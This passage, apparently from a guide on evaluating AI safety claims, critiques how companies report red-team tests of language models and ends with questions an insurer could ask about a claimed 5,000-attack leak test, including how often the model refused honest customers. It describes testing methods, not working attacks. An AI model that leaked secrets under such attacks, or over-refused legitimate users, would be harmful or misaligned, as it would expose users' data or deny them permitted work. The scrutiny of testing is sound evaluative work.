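Reporting was also selective. Only three of the six accounts included specific examples of what the testers found, and none gave the full cost. Kaur found little improvement in a preliminary review of nine documents from leading AI companies. Only one result included the exact numbers of failures and trials. In that result, Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive a bad response.

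Even complete numbers may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likens the problem to a medical trial that compares survival after three years on one treatment with survival after two years on another. If one supplier counts single messages and another counts sessions of 50 attempts, a 2 per cent success rate for the first could be equivalent to 64 per cent for the second.

What a test finds also depends on who does the testing. Experts tend to look for problems in their own field, while crowdworkers often have less than an hour. Feffer and colleagues also describe a conflict of interest, because employees may hesitate to recommend stopping a release and outsiders usually have no power to stop one. All six tests found problems, and none led the company to withhold the model. A company can repair a fault and then release the product, so that alone does not prove the tests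 were for show. But it was often impossible to tell from the public accounts whether the repairs had worked. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks the findings, repairs the faults and checks the repairs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about the field and respond with case studies from Microsoft's own tests. These studies show that red teams can find serious faults in whole products, including ordinary software faults that a list of prompts would miss. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish, so the studies cannot settle the complaint about selective reporting. Better evidence for red teaming comes from its critics, who found that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

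Kennedy and colleagues argue that government-backed public testing by third parties can bring in people whom a company would not think to hire. In late 2024 they ran an exercise with Singapore's media regulator to test language models for cultural bias, with participants from nine countries working in their own languages. The exercise produced material for new tests, and a company's English-speaking staff could hardly have done the same work.

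Such exercises widen the pool of testers more than they reduce companies' control. In the exercise on office software, the owners applied to take part, so a company worried about its product could stay away. Kennedy and colleagues do not name the US government body that helped organise it, which is odd given that they argue for public accountability. An independent body with the right to choose the product, set the scope and publish the results would better address the critics' concerns. Kaur suggests that independent evaluators should also judge whether a test's design can support the company's claim, and that companies should state their criteria before they see the results.

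### Questions to ask about a claim

Suppose a supplier tells the insurer that independent experts red-teamed its assistant with 5,000 attacks and found no leaks. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for people planning a test, and many of them are just as useful to a buyer. The insurer could ask:

- Which version did the experts attack, and did it have the same instructions, documents, tools and filters as the product on sale? What has changed since?
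- Which secrets did they try to obtain, and what counted as a leak? Would half an address have counted?
- What was out of scope? If the answer includes the document search or the sign-in page, the insurer needs a separate test of those.
- Who were the experts, who paid them, and may they publish a disagreement with the supplier?
- Did they know how the defences worked, and could they change their approach after each failure? How long did they have?
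- Were the 5,000 attacks separate ideas or rewordings of fifty? How many times did the experts run each one?
- Did they find the leaks that someone had planted to check their work? If nobody planted any, how does the supplier know that they would have noticed one?
- How many honest customers did the same version turn away?
- Did earlier rounds find leaks? If so, what did the supplier change, and who attacked the repaired version?
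- May the insurer read the full report, including the number of attempts and successes for each kind of secret?
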